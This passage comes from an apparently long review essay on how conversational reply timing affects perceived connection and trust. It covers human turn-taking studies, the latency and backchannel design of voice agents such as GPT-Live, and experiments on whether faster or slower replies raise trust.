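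Study 3 did manipulate timing. The researchers took a clip of about ten turns from each of six of the conversations and edited only the gaps between turns, which originally averaged 279 milliseconds. In one version they cut each gap to a fifth of its length, for an average of 56 milliseconds, and in another they doubled it, for an average of 557. Then 450 people recruited online listened to all six clips, each in a randomly chosen version, and judged how connected the speakers felt and how much they were enjoying themselves.

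The listeners rated the speakers in the fast versions as more connected, and as enjoying themselves more, than in the originals. They rated the slow versions lower than the originals on enjoyment, but not reliably lower on connection. The effects were modest, with the average ratings of the fast and slow versions less than ten points apart on a 100-point scale. But the words and voices were identical, so the timing must have caused the difference.

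These listeners, however, were onlookers judging whether two other people were getting on, which someone can do without feeling anything towards either of them. The same caution applies to the infant experiments with onlookers. Even the slow versions in Study 3 had average gaps shorter than 0.8 seconds. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when engineers cut an agent's latency from 3 seconds to 0.8.

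### When the line causes the delay

Experiments with delayed calls come closer to the missing test because they change the timing for the speakers themselves. Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn (2013), in *Conversational Flow Promotes Solidarity*, had 36 pairs of strangers chat about holidays over headsets for five minutes. For some pairs, the sound arrived one second late during the second half. These pairs felt less belonging and unity than the other pairs, by a little under one point on a nine-point scale.

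The researchers then checked whether people could allow for the delay if they knew about it. In a second experiment, warning some pairs in advance that the connection might be poor made no difference. In a third, 134 visitors to a job fair talked by video, some with a delay that grew to 1.5 seconds. When the delay began, half of the people who had one saw an on-screen message about connection problems. They still felt less belonging and unity than people without a delay. The message may have improved only their sense of understanding each other, and that result was marginal.

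This is the most relevant human evidence for voice agents, whose users also know that any delay is technical. It suggests that knowing the cause doesn't stop the feeling. The evidence isn't very strong, because the effects in the last two experiments were close to the threshold for statistical significance. A delayed line slows replies, but it also makes people seem to interrupt each other, because each hears the other late and both start talking at once. A slow agent on a good line would cause less of this overlap, so it might do less harm.

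People who don't know about a delay on the line tend to blame each other for slow replies. *Why are you so slow?* (2014) found that delays of up to 1.2 seconds had no effect on how callers rated the quality of the call, but made them think the other person was less attentive and less conscientious. A late reply has many plausible explanations, such as the person being tired, unsure or thinking about something else, and a fault on the line is not the first one people think of.

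Even very short delays seem to upset the rhythm of conversation. Julie Boland and colleagues had people answer yes/no questions, either over Zoom or played on their own computer. Answers took three times as long over Zoom (The NESS, 2021), averaging 976 milliseconds compared with 297 (Marginal Revolution, *How to talk on Zoom*, 2023). In conversations, gaps between turns averaged 487 milliseconds over Zoom and 135 in person. Transmission took only 30 to 70 milliseconds each way, according to University of Michigan's *Zoom disrupts the rhythm of conversation*, so a round trip would add at most 140 milliseconds, less than half of that difference.

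Boland's explanation is that brain rhythms normally synchronize with the partner's syllables, and that small, irregular delays disrupt this. In Route Fifty's *Got Zoom Fatigue?* (2021), she calls the evidence indirect, because her team neither measured brain rhythms nor varied the delay. Levinson and Torreira doubt that such rhythms could control turn-taking on their own, since turns vary widely in length. Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Levinson and Torreira report that people take turns slightly faster on the telephone than face to face.

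### When a pause is welcome

The effect of a delay can depend on who is talking to whom. In *The Fragility of Intergroup Relations* (2008), Pearson, West and colleagues had 72 pairs of students discuss the Iraq war or the 2004 US presidential election over closed-circuit television. Some pairs had a one-second delay, which they didn't notice. When one student was white and the other Black or Latino, the delay made both more anxious and less interested in further contact. When both were white or both belonged to a minority, they were if anything less anxious with the delay, and they thought their partners were less anxious too. The researchers argue that people expect conversations with members of other groups to be tense, so they interpret an ambiguous pause as a sign of tension.

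Friendship also affects how people experience long gaps. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, looked at gaps of more than two seconds in 261 conversations between strangers and 65 between friends. Friends had more of them. As a long gap approached, strangers' feelings of connection fell and friends' feelings rose, though both changes only just reached statistical significance. Three raters who didn't know which pairs were friends watched 100 clips and found the strangers' gaps more awkward, especially the longest ones.

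Friends' gaps contained laughter more often than strangers' did, and led to a change of subject less often. Any stretch without words was counted as a gap, so people were still communicating during some of them. A voice agent that says nothing for three seconds usually gives no such signals, so its silence is probably more like a stranger's than a friend's. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people simply respond to speed. They seem to interpret a pause based on who is pausing and what the two have just said.

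### A signal that people can't fake

Templeton and colleagues describe a fast reply as an honest signal, a cue that observers can rely on because it is hard to produce without the quality it indicates. They reason that because replies within about 250 milliseconds are too fast for conscious control, a person who replies that quickly must predict what her partner will say and when he will stop, which requires paying attention and understanding him. Nobody can fake this, they argue, so people are right to take a quick reply as a sign of connection. Thalia Wheatley, the senior researcher, said in Allen (2022), *Psychologists Have Found a Way to Measure When People 'Click'*, "That kind of responsiveness can't be gamed." She said her team's intuition was that the only way to shrink the gaps is to really listen.

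The argument is good, but "can't" is too strong even for people. Someone who can't control a gap to the millisecond can still decide early what to say, stop listening, and reply the moment her partner finishes. Meyer's review makes this more plausible, because it finds that listening and planning compete for attention. Templeton and colleagues concede that in an argument, fast replies might show that two people are not listening to each other. Slow replies can also mislead, since a person speaking a foreign language may follow every word and still answer late.

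Treating a short gap before a reply as proof of attention and understanding assumes that nothing else can produce one. This assumption fails for a machine, because an agent's delay depends on engineering choices such as the size of the model and the speed of the hardware. Engineers can shorten the delay without improving the agent's understanding. A faster reply can even be a worse one, since a model that reasons for longer will often give a better answer.

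Study 3 already showed this failure with human voices. When the researchers edited recorded conversations to shorten the gaps to 56 milliseconds, listeners thought the speakers were more connected, although the editing hadn't changed what the speakers felt. Reply speed was a reliable sign of connection only when the speakers themselves set the timing.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this could mislead someone. Suppose a person who understands you answers within 300 milliseconds 60% of the time, and a person who doesn't does so 30% of the time. Each quick reply then doubles the odds that the person understands you. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance you were understood, three quick replies would raise it to 89%. Now suppose an agent answers that quickly 60% of the time whether or not it understands you. Its quick replies are not evidence of understanding, so your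 estimate should stay at 50% however many you hear, but if you judged the agent like a person out of habit, you would still reach 89% after three.

In practice, the user would soon correct some of this error by listening to what the agent says. The agent's timing is also somewhat informative, because an agent that replies promptly without interrupting has at least detected that the user was speaking and has now stopped. That is useful to know, but a person's quick reply implies far more.

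It isn't clear whether people carry this habit over to machines. They might discount an agent's speed because they know that computers are fast, or the feeling might persist anyway, as it did for the callers who knew about the bad connection. Allen reports that Wheatley expected faster replies to make people feel more connected to AI systems too. The experiments by Wheatley's team make that a reasonable prediction, but they used only human voices.

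## How is a voice agent's timing set, and what is it tuned for?

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode twice, and the three versions show the main ways of timing a reply. Suppose a user tells each version, "My manager picked apart my report in front of the whole team," pauses for a second to collect herself, and then adds, "and I just sat there."

The original version was a cascade, in which three models run in sequence. The first transcribes her words, a language model writes an answer, and the third reads it aloud. The delays add up, and the transcript leaves out her tone, so the language model can't tell that her voice shook. Agora, a company that sells real-time audio services, measured about five seconds per turn for this version. The language model may well account for most of that. In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) built two simple cascades that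 took seven to eight seconds to reply, with little of that time spent on transcription or speech synthesis. Cascades can be faster, though. Xu and colleagues describe systems that interpret a sentence before the speaker has finished it, and start speaking before they have planned the whole response.

The second version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound, which saved time and preserved the user's tone. But the model still worked in turns, so it needed a turn detector, a much smaller model that monitored the audio for silence. The large model started processing only after the detector classified the user's turn as finished.

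Her one-second pause is a problem for this design. If the detector waits half a second, the agent starts answering before she gets to "and I just sat there". If it waits 1.2 seconds, she can finish, but every reply in the conversation comes at least 1.2 seconds after her last word. Developers can trade interruptions against delays. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists separate sensitivity settings for detecting the start and end of speech. Some newer detectors also use the meaning of the words, but that wouldn't necessarily help here, because she paused after a complete sentence.

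GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has no turn detector between the user and the model. It is full-duplex, and many times a second the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. In *Interaction Models*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes its own similar system in more detail. Its model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. If the user pauses for one second, the model has five chances to speak, murmur or stay silent, and it keeps listening throughout.

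A full-duplex model can still misjudge a pause. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test of conversational timing, Nvidia's open-weight full-duplex model PersonaPlex started talking during 30% of the test pauses when Soltani and Boulianne ran the test, and during 44 to 48% when Züfle and colleagues did. GPT-Live seems to have improved on earlier systems in at least one product. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than previous turn-based systems. The improvement came from answering later, which gave learners more time to think.

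### Talking while another model thinks

A model that has to react several times a second can't pause for long, so GPT-Live passes questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a larger model (GPT-5.5 at launch). If the user asks whether her manager broke any employment rules, the voice model can say that it will check, keep talking with her, and work the result into the conversation when it arrives.

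Uberti and Malkani explain how OpenAI made this fast enough. When a voice session starts, the server also opens a session with the larger model and loads the initial context, so the larger model is ready before the first question reaches it. The voice model can keep the exchange going only briefly, so the team counted all the time spent consulting the larger model as part of a "responsiveness budget". They adjusted how much the larger model reasons and how long its output can be to stay within that budget. The pace of the conversation therefore limits how much the model reasons about an answer, although OpenAI lets users choose a slower setting with more reasoning.

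Other developers have similar designs. Thinking Machines also pairs its fast model with a slower one in the background, and the fast model brings in the slower model's results when it suits what the user is doing. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* advertises a model that "thinks and narrates its progress in real time".

OpenAI also keeps the sound on a separate path from everything else, so a slow search can't stall the voice. If sound arrives late over the network, the system can stretch the sound it already has to cover the gap, then play slightly faster to catch up. When a conversation gets too long for the model's memory, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a condensed version of the conversation and switches to it without a pause.

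These are sensible ways to prevent glitches, but the agent may then sound just as fluent when the larger model is performing poorly, unless the agent tells the user about the problem.

### How fast are current systems?

OpenAI published no latency measurements when it launched GPT-Live, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. Uberti and Malkani give only the aim of "sub-second responsiveness". Li and Crew (2026) announced Google's Gemini 4 Live on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports Google's figure of 0.39 seconds to the first sound. Google says this is over three times faster than its September model, Gemini 3.8 Live, which must therefore have taken more than 1.1 seconds.

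Thinking Machines tested its own model against several competitors. The table combines its results with figures from Google, Agora and the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

| System | Reported delay (seconds) | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 | Google |
| Thinking Machines' interaction model | 0.40 | Thinking Machines |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | Thinking Machines |
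| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.96 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | Thinking Machines |
| GPT-Live in ChatGPT | about 1.0 (median) | implied by Agora's figures |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | Thinking Machines |
| GPT-Realtime-2, maximum reasoning | 1.63 | Thinking Machines |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 | Thinking Machines |

Rankings across different tests have little value, as the two figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live show. Even so, the fastest systems now reply about as quickly as the Danish speakers in the study by Stivers and colleagues.

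The need to reply quickly also limits how capable the talking model can be. More reasoning added almost half a second to GPT-Realtime-2's delay, and Thinking Machines says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation. OpenAI evidently doesn't put speed above everything else, since in this test GPT-Realtime-2 took twice as long to reply as the version before it.

GPT-Live may have gained more from being predictable than from being fast. Agora found that GPT-Live's median delay was only 205 milliseconds shorter than Advanced Voice Mode's. But one in ten of Advanced Voice Mode's replies took more than 2.3 seconds, nearly double its median. For GPT-Live, the delay that one in ten replies exceeded was only 104 milliseconds above the median. This consistency could matter a lot to a contingency detector like Movellan's, which depends on replies arriving when the listener expects them.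 However, Agora stops timing at the first audible sound, so it would count "let me check" as a reply.

GPT-Live became the default for ChatGPT's voice mode, with a smaller version for people on the free plan, so many people can hear its timing. OpenAI reported at launch that more than 150 million people a week were using features such as Voice and Dictation. That figure overstates GPT-Live's audience because it includes people who only dictate messages and never hear a reply.

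### Backchannels with a dial

Earlier full-duplex models picked up backchannels as a by-product of learning from recorded conversations, so developers could not directly control how often the models murmured. Züfle and colleagues built a small network that reads the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the conversation so far. The network has a threshold that gives developers direct control over how often the model backchannels.

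Suppose the agent estimates the probability of a backchannel at 0.4 after the user says "report" and at 0.6 after "team". It will backchannel once if the threshold is 0.5 and twice if it is 0.3. Crossing the threshold inserts a marker that forces a backchannel, but the model chooses the word, such as "yeah" or "uh-huh". The researchers trained the model so that it doesn't learn to insert the marker itself, so the threshold determines when backchannels happen.

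They trained the component on about 2,000 hours of English telephone conversations, to which they added extra backchannels where the listener had been silent. They set the normal threshold to match the rate in another set of conversations, where people produced 574 backchannels in 137 minutes, or about four a minute. In the benchmark, PersonaPlex backchannelled almost twice as often at that threshold as it had without the component, and more than five times as often at the lowest threshold they tried.

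The change made PersonaPlex worse at waiting. Without the component, it started talking during 44% of the pauses taken from real conversations. With the component, it did so during 63% at the normal threshold and 77% at the lowest. A smaller model did no worse on these pauses at its normal threshold, so the problem isn't inevitable. But someone who turned up the backchannels to make PersonaPlex seem attentive could easily end up with an agent that talks over people.

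Twelve people then rated how appropriate the backchannels sounded in 35 short clips. Real human backchannels scored 4.34 out of 5, the model's scored 4.37, and real ones moved to random moments scored 3.77. The model's timing therefore sounded about as appropriate as a person's, at least to people listening to someone else's conversation. Random timing was clearly worse but still scored fairly well. Every version included backchannels, so the ratings don't measure how much they add.

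OpenAI doesn't describe a threshold like this in GPT-Live. Instead, developers who build on the model can shape its pace and conversational style with written instructions, so a company with no expertise in speech can influence the timing too.

### What counts as good timing?

A developer needs a standard to tune towards, and recordings of people talking are the obvious one. *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) bases a score on such recordings. It trains a model on 250 hours of conversation between people to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model divides the two seconds into four parts and predicts whether each of the two speakers will be talking in each part, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. The score depends on the probability, p, that the model gave to the pattern that actually followed. The penalty is −ln(p), which is about 1.6 if p was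 20% and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

A system scores well on this measure by sounding typical. A premature reply can lower its score as much as a late one, and so can too many backchannels. It earns no extra credit for being faster or more attentive than people are.

But people may not want an assistant to behave like a stranger on the telephone. In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in the United States and Britain whether an AI should listen, backchannel or take the floor at various points in a user's speech. The participants read the speech a piece at a time, so they couldn't judge with hindsight. Five people judged each sample, and the researchers trained the model on the split in their answers. If three people chose listening and two chose backchannelling, the training targets were 60% and 40%.

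The answers depended on the situation. Participants chose backchannels about five percentage points more often in tutoring, planning and interviews than in negotiation, persuasion and social chat, where they had the AI take the floor about six points more often. Kim and colleagues used these judgments to generate 1,623 hours of artificial dialogue and trained PersonaPlex on it. Listeners rated the resulting model's naturalness at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the original. The gain was small, and there was none in interviews.

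More relevant to exploitation, the study found that a model trained on 2,400 recorded telephone conversations predicted people's choices less well than one trained on 240 annotated utterances. The researchers noticed that the first model stayed silent more often and backchannelled less than participants preferred. If that holds up, tuning for preference could produce an agent that backchannels more than a human listener would. But the participants were reading, and might find the same backchannels irritating when spoken.

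In the persuasion scenario, participants judged what the AI should do, so the preference data don't measure which timing would change someone's mind. A developer could collect data on that and tune the timing to persuade instead.

OpenAI evaluated GPT-Live for "pleasantness" and conversational flow. People had matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and the older Advanced Voice Mode, then compared them on turn-taking, interruptions, naturalness and overall preference. They preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and the smaller version 69.2% of the time. These comparisons don't isolate timing, because the new system also gave better answers. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained the model on the ratings, though a company that measures pleasantness presumably prefers to release the more pleasant model.

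Artificial Analysis found that people generally preferred models that began speaking sooner. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which began speaking after 0.96 seconds, had a preference rating of 1,046, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, which took 1.54 seconds, had a rating of 699. On the usual Elo scale, which converts head-to-head votes into ratings, that gap means people would choose the Gemini model about 88% of the time. But the models also differ in what they say and how they sound, so the delay may explain only part of the preference.

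### When models beat people at timing

Benchmarks give developers another target, and Full-Duplex-Bench is an influential one. Its first version tests whether a model stays silent when the user pauses, backchannels without taking over, replies promptly when the user finishes, and responds to interruptions. A later version adds background speech and remarks meant for someone else. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its index of speech models in June, part of this benchmark made up a third of the score. OpenAI advertises that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-Realtime-2.1.

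These skills are mostly useful, and the top five models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* score between 97% and 98.9% on the part of them it tests. The leaderboard also lists Raon SpeechChat, which produces its first sound after 0.04 seconds. That is far sooner than people typically reply, but it counts as an improvement because the measure treats less delay as always better.

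Soltani and Boulianne applied the test to people. They built a French version from telephone calls, mostly between friends and family, and from hotel-booking dialogues in which a hidden person played the machine. The people in these recordings rarely started talking during each other's pauses, and they usually replied within a few hundred milliseconds. After an interruption, however, they took 1.6 seconds to respond in the telephone calls and 2.2 seconds in the hotel dialogues. PersonaPlex took 0.35 and 0.60 seconds, so it did much better than the people on this measure.

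The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between optimising the metrics and keeping a conversation natural. Their evidence is indirect. They showed that natural conversation doesn't get the best scores, so a developer who keeps improving the scores will at some point move away from it, but they didn't train a model to score higher and then ask listeners whether it sounded worse. Züfle and colleagues show such a conflict more directly. Their lowest threshold gave PersonaPlex more backchannels, a better match to the timing of human backchannels, and replies after only 0.015 seconds, all of which the benchmark rewards. Anyone who looked only at those three measures would have chosen that threshold, even though it also gave the model its worst results on pauses.

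PersonaPlex is an English model, and the French test shows that it can respond quickly to speech it barely understands. When speakers in the telephone calls interrupted, it responded within about a third of a second on average, but its responses scored 0.15 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.7 in English. It responded faster in English, so its timing carried some information. But a French speaker who took its quick responses as a sign that it was following her would have been almost entirely wrong.

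### Is anyone tuning timing for use?

None of these targets is an engagement metric. Neither OpenAI's accounts of GPT-Live nor Thinking Machines' account of its model mentions minutes of use, session length or return rate as something the model's timing should increase. McNeal reports claims from Google about Gemini 4 Live's speed, reasoning and task performance.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested GPT-Live on real traffic by sending a growing share of voice sessions through it while users continued to hear Advanced Voice Mode. This could reveal technical faults, such as delays for users far from a data centre, but because users didn't hear GPT-Live, it couldn't show whether the new timing made them talk for longer.

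The suspicion that companies tune timing to keep people talking is therefore an inference from what they could do and what they might gain. They certainly have the means. Backchannels can have a dial, developers can change an agent's pace with a sentence, and a company that runs a voice service can see how long people use it. (OpenAI's message records may leave out brief murmurs, which would make their effect harder to study.)

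The motive varies by business. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, so it earns more from longer conversations. But the developer pays that bill, and a company like Yelp, which uses the model to take reservations and food orders, has little reason to prolong a call. ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed price, so extra minutes lose OpenAI money unless they make people less likely to cancel. A companion app that sells time with a character would have a much clearer incentive to prolong conversations.

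No developer mentions engagement in these accounts, but that isn't strong evidence against the suspicion either, since developers are unlikely to admit to it in a launch announcement. The documents do support a weaker version of the fourth link, one that includes tuning for preference as well as for use. OpenAI measures how pleasant its agent is to talk to, and Kim and colleagues train directly on what people say they want. People who find an agent pleasant for ten minutes may also come back to it more often, but neither group reports whether they do.

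## Do faster or better-timed replies make people trust an agent more?

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis measured which agents people prefer, but a person can prefer an agent without trusting it. Suppose a user asks her voice agent whether to complain to human resources about her manager, and it says yes. She may like talking to it. She may feel that it cares about her and that she can safely confide in it, which researchers call affective trust. She may believe that it is competent and its answers are right, which is cognitive trust. She may also act on the advice and send the complaint. Timing could change any one of these without changing the others. Cognitive trust and acting on advice matter most to the claim that timing makes people rely on an agent more than they should.

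### Slow replies in spoken conversation

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people wearing virtual reality headsets speak with nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. A language model wrote the characters' replies during the conversation. A character began its answer 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds after the person finished speaking. During the wait, it did nothing, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Everyone experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behavior.

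People rated each character afterwards, and longer delays made every rating worse. The effect size, partial eta squared, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the delay explains after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.42 for how quick the character seemed, 0.13 for the impression it made, 0.11 for how absorbed people felt, and about 0.07 for both competence and willingness to talk to it again. People clearly noticed the delay, but it affected their ratings of the character's competence much less.

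Even the competence rating is hard to interpret, because people agreed or disagreed that the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and someone could disagree just because a slow character didn't feel interactive. The researchers suggest that delays affect trust, but they didn't ask about trust directly or test whether people followed advice.

When the characters waited in silence, people rated those that took 6.5 seconds to reply worse on every question than those that took 1.5 seconds. Between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, the only reliable difference was in how quick the character seemed. At the end, 31 people chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, compared with the 18 expected by chance. But most current voice agents reply in less than 1.5 seconds, so the experiment shows that slow replies hurt ratings but gives little evidence about whether replying as fast as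 a person helps.

### Filling the wait

The thinking pose and the "hmm" made the 4.0- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but they didn't reliably improve any other rating compared with silence. The loading icon didn't reliably improve anything. Even so, 35 of the 54 people ranked the human-like fillers first for future use.

*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) tested gestures and speech separately. Its 18 participants talked in virtual reality to a character who played a childhood friend and took about two seconds to reply. During the delay, he stayed silent, said something like "um", made a gesture such as tapping his fingers on the table, or had a loading icon above his head. The gestures made him seem more lifelike and socially present than the icon did, and the icon made him seem less human. The researchers recommend gestures because gestures preserve "the illusion of conversing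 with a thinking entity". These findings are about how human the character seemed, so they don't show whether people believed him. They also depend on his having a body, which most voice agents lack.

Earlier results on spoken fillers are mixed. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites evidence that fillers make a wait more acceptable, and that fillers suited to the conversation make an agent seem more competent. It also cites an experiment in which fillers made voice agents seem less intelligent, and another in which they made customers suspect a sales agent's motives and become less willing to buy. Fillers like "hmm" may make an agent seem more human without making people trust it more.

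### When slower seems more thoughtful

In text, a slow answer can seem better than a quick one. For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States use a chatbot for writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or for advice, such as how to help a coworker who couldn't focus. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word appeared, then wrote at the same pace for everyone. Each person experienced only one of these delays.

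People rated answers as more thoughtful after waiting 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after waiting 2 seconds (5.76), with a partial eta squared of 0.037. They also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings didn't differ reliably from either. The same model wrote all the answers, so the wait is the most likely cause of these differences.

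Tan and Nov's team explain this with the effort heuristic, people's tendency to think something is better if they believe more effort went into it. A longer wait seems to imply more thought. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% wondered whether something was wrong with the system or the connection, mostly after the longest waits.

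In the study, people's agreement with "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" didn't vary reliably with the delay, and neither did how often they copied its text or sent it new requests. NYU Tandon's summary of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, nevertheless warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. The tasks had no single correct answer, so the researchers couldn't compare trust with accuracy.

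If the effort heuristic does affect trust, a company that wanted people to trust its agent's advice more would slow the agent down, at least on hard questions, which is the reverse of the usual worry about fast agents. This would be as misleading as a quick reply that falsely suggests understanding, because the delay would come from a timer. A delay can be informative when the model is using it to reason.

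The heuristic also seems to depend on how hard people think the task is. *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, describes seven studies by Efendić and colleagues. People rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones if a person had made them, but less accurate if an algorithm had. They apparently thought that prediction was hard for people and easy for algorithms. When the researchers varied the task's difficulty directly, speed affected ratings of human and algorithmic predictions in much the same way.

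Older chatbot experiments reviewed in the thesis also had conflicting results on the best speed. Moon (1999) found that messages were most persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds, and less so after 0 to 1 or 13 to 18 seconds. Holtgraves and colleagues (2007) found that people thought a chatbot was more reliable when it replied after 1 second than after 10.

### Pauses that fit the moment

A well-timed pause might also show care. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how listeners used silence in ten counselling videos and built a text agent that imitated them. It answered direct questions at once, waited two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify, and could pause for much longer when someone was distressed. Twenty-five people used this agent, and another 25 used one that always replied as soon as it could. Each person role-played seeking help with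 a career problem and a relationship problem, in either order.

In the career conversation, people who used the agent with fitted pauses gave it 5.45 out of 7 for affective trust, while those who used the other agent gave it 4.73 (r = 0.32, a moderate effect). A randomly chosen person from the first group would have given a higher rating than one from the second about 68% of the time. The relationship conversation showed no reliable difference in affective trust. Cognitive trust, measured partly by asking whether people would have reservations about acting on the agent's advice, didn't rise reliably in either conversation.

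Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of careful thought mattered more for the career problem because it called for practical advice as well as sympathy. That is possible, but one could just as easily have predicted a larger effect on affective trust in the relationship conversation. They compared the groups on six ratings in each of two conversations, and one result at p = 0.024 out of twelve comparisons is weak evidence.

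The agents differed in more than timing. The one with fitted pauses had extra instructions about what to say, and would sometimes guide a distressed user through a breathing exercise. While it paused, a status line could read "Assistant is reflecting quietly", whereas the other agent's showed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". The researchers checked that the two agents' replies were broadly similar in meaning, but this check could easily miss a slightly warmer tone. One of the three questions about affective trust was also whether the agent's pace made it seem caring, so the score partly measured what people thought of the pauses.

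Some participants disliked the pauses. One said that if an AI is slow, "it means you didn't even put in the effort", which is the opposite of the effort heuristic. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a three-second silence that suggests deliberation in text is more likely to come across as a connection error or awkwardness in a voice call.

### Do people believe a quick answer?

Lavnikevich came close to testing trust inflation directly, because she knew which answers were right and varied the delay before them. She had 34 people read 100 questions aloud (such as which planet has the shortest day) and hear a prepared answer in a synthetic voice after 0.4 or 6 seconds. The participants knew that half the answers were wrong, and had to say whether they believed each one. Another 36 people did the same experiment in text.

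Lavnikevich expected people to believe quick answers more often when the question was simple, and slow answers more often when it needed an explanation. The table gives the share of answers that people believed.

| Medium and type of question | After 0.4 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Text, complex | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Speech, simple | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Speech, complex | 71.7% | 68.7% |

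The text results leaned the way she expected. In speech, people believed quick answers slightly more often for both kinds of question, but none of the differences between delays, in text or speech, was statistically reliable. The average advantage of quick answers in speech was 2.3 percentage points (partial eta squared 0.048, p = 0.2), which could be chance or a real effect too small to confirm with 34 people.

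The delay also made little difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones. So if quick speech did make people believe more answers, it must have done so about equally for right and wrong ones. That would be trust inflation, but it would be small compared with the excessive trust people showed regardless of the delay, since they believed 68% of the spoken answers although they knew that only half were right.

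This experiment may have been too artificial to produce much of a social response. Participants pressed a button before and after reading each question, and nearly three-quarters disagreed that the exchange felt like a real conversation. The warning about wrong answers probably also made them concentrate on the content. Most said they had relied on what they already knew, and few thought response time had influenced them much. By contrast, people asking for advice about a manager have less to check the answer against.

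Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, found much larger differences in trust, but it isn't clear how much of them, if any, came from timing, because the assistants also differed in other ways. In the study, 49 people talked online to three voice assistants with added delays of 0, 4.5 and 9 seconds. The assistants' average trust ratings were 4.79, 3.11 and 2.76 out of 7, respectively. The one with no added delay was also warm, corrected its mistakes and had a clear voice. The one with a 4.5-second delay was emotionless, didn't correct mistakes and had background noise. The slowest was irritable and sometimes gave irrelevant answers, and its sound kept cutting out. Varying everything together made sense for the study's purpose, which was to create good and bad experiences and see how people's voices changed.

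A pilot study with a talking robot, *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), gives a similarly suggestive result. People trusted the robot more when it was responsive and adapted to them, although they didn't reliably do better on the tasks. This gain in trust shrank when the robot repeatedly failed to recognise their speech. Its responsiveness involved more than timing, so the study can't show whether better timing alone would have raised trust. It does suggest that a responsive manner can't make up for repeatedly mishearing people.

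None of the experiments on spoken agents described here tested whether people act on a quicker agent's advice. The closest evidence comes from work by Park and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues summarise. Slower responses made people trust an algorithm more and follow its advice more often when the advice was accurate, but had the opposite effect when it was inaccurate. The delay therefore seems to have brought people's trust closer to the algorithm's actual accuracy.

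One reason could be that waiting gives people time to think for themselves. Tan and colleagues call deliberate delays "positive friction" and cite evidence that they can reduce overreliance on AI. People might therefore accept more bad advice from a fast voice agent simply because they have less time to doubt it. That would be a real problem, but it could happen without a social detector.

Xu and colleagues argue that trust should be measured separately from how people interpret an agent's manner. The next table shows how differently these experiments measured trust.

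| Study | Liking or comfort | Affective trust | Belief in competence or answers | Acting on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslych and colleagues, speech | Better when faster | Not measured | Better when faster, on one mixed question | Not measured |
| Tan and colleagues, text | Not measured separately | Not measured | More thoughtful when slower; trust in the information unchanged | Copying text unchanged |
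| Jiang and colleagues, text | Smoother with fitted pauses | Higher in one of two conversations | Unchanged | Asked only about reservations |
| Lavnikevich, text and speech | Not a main measure | Not measured | No reliable change | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues, speech | Better for the fastest assistant, cause unclear | Not separated from other trust | General trust higher for the fastest assistant, cause unclear | Not measured |

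Timing has a clearer effect on how pleasant, human or thoughtful an agent seems than on whether people believe it. These experiments don't rule out an effect on belief, especially a small one, but they give little reason to assume that a more pleasant agent is also more trusted.

### Three explanations

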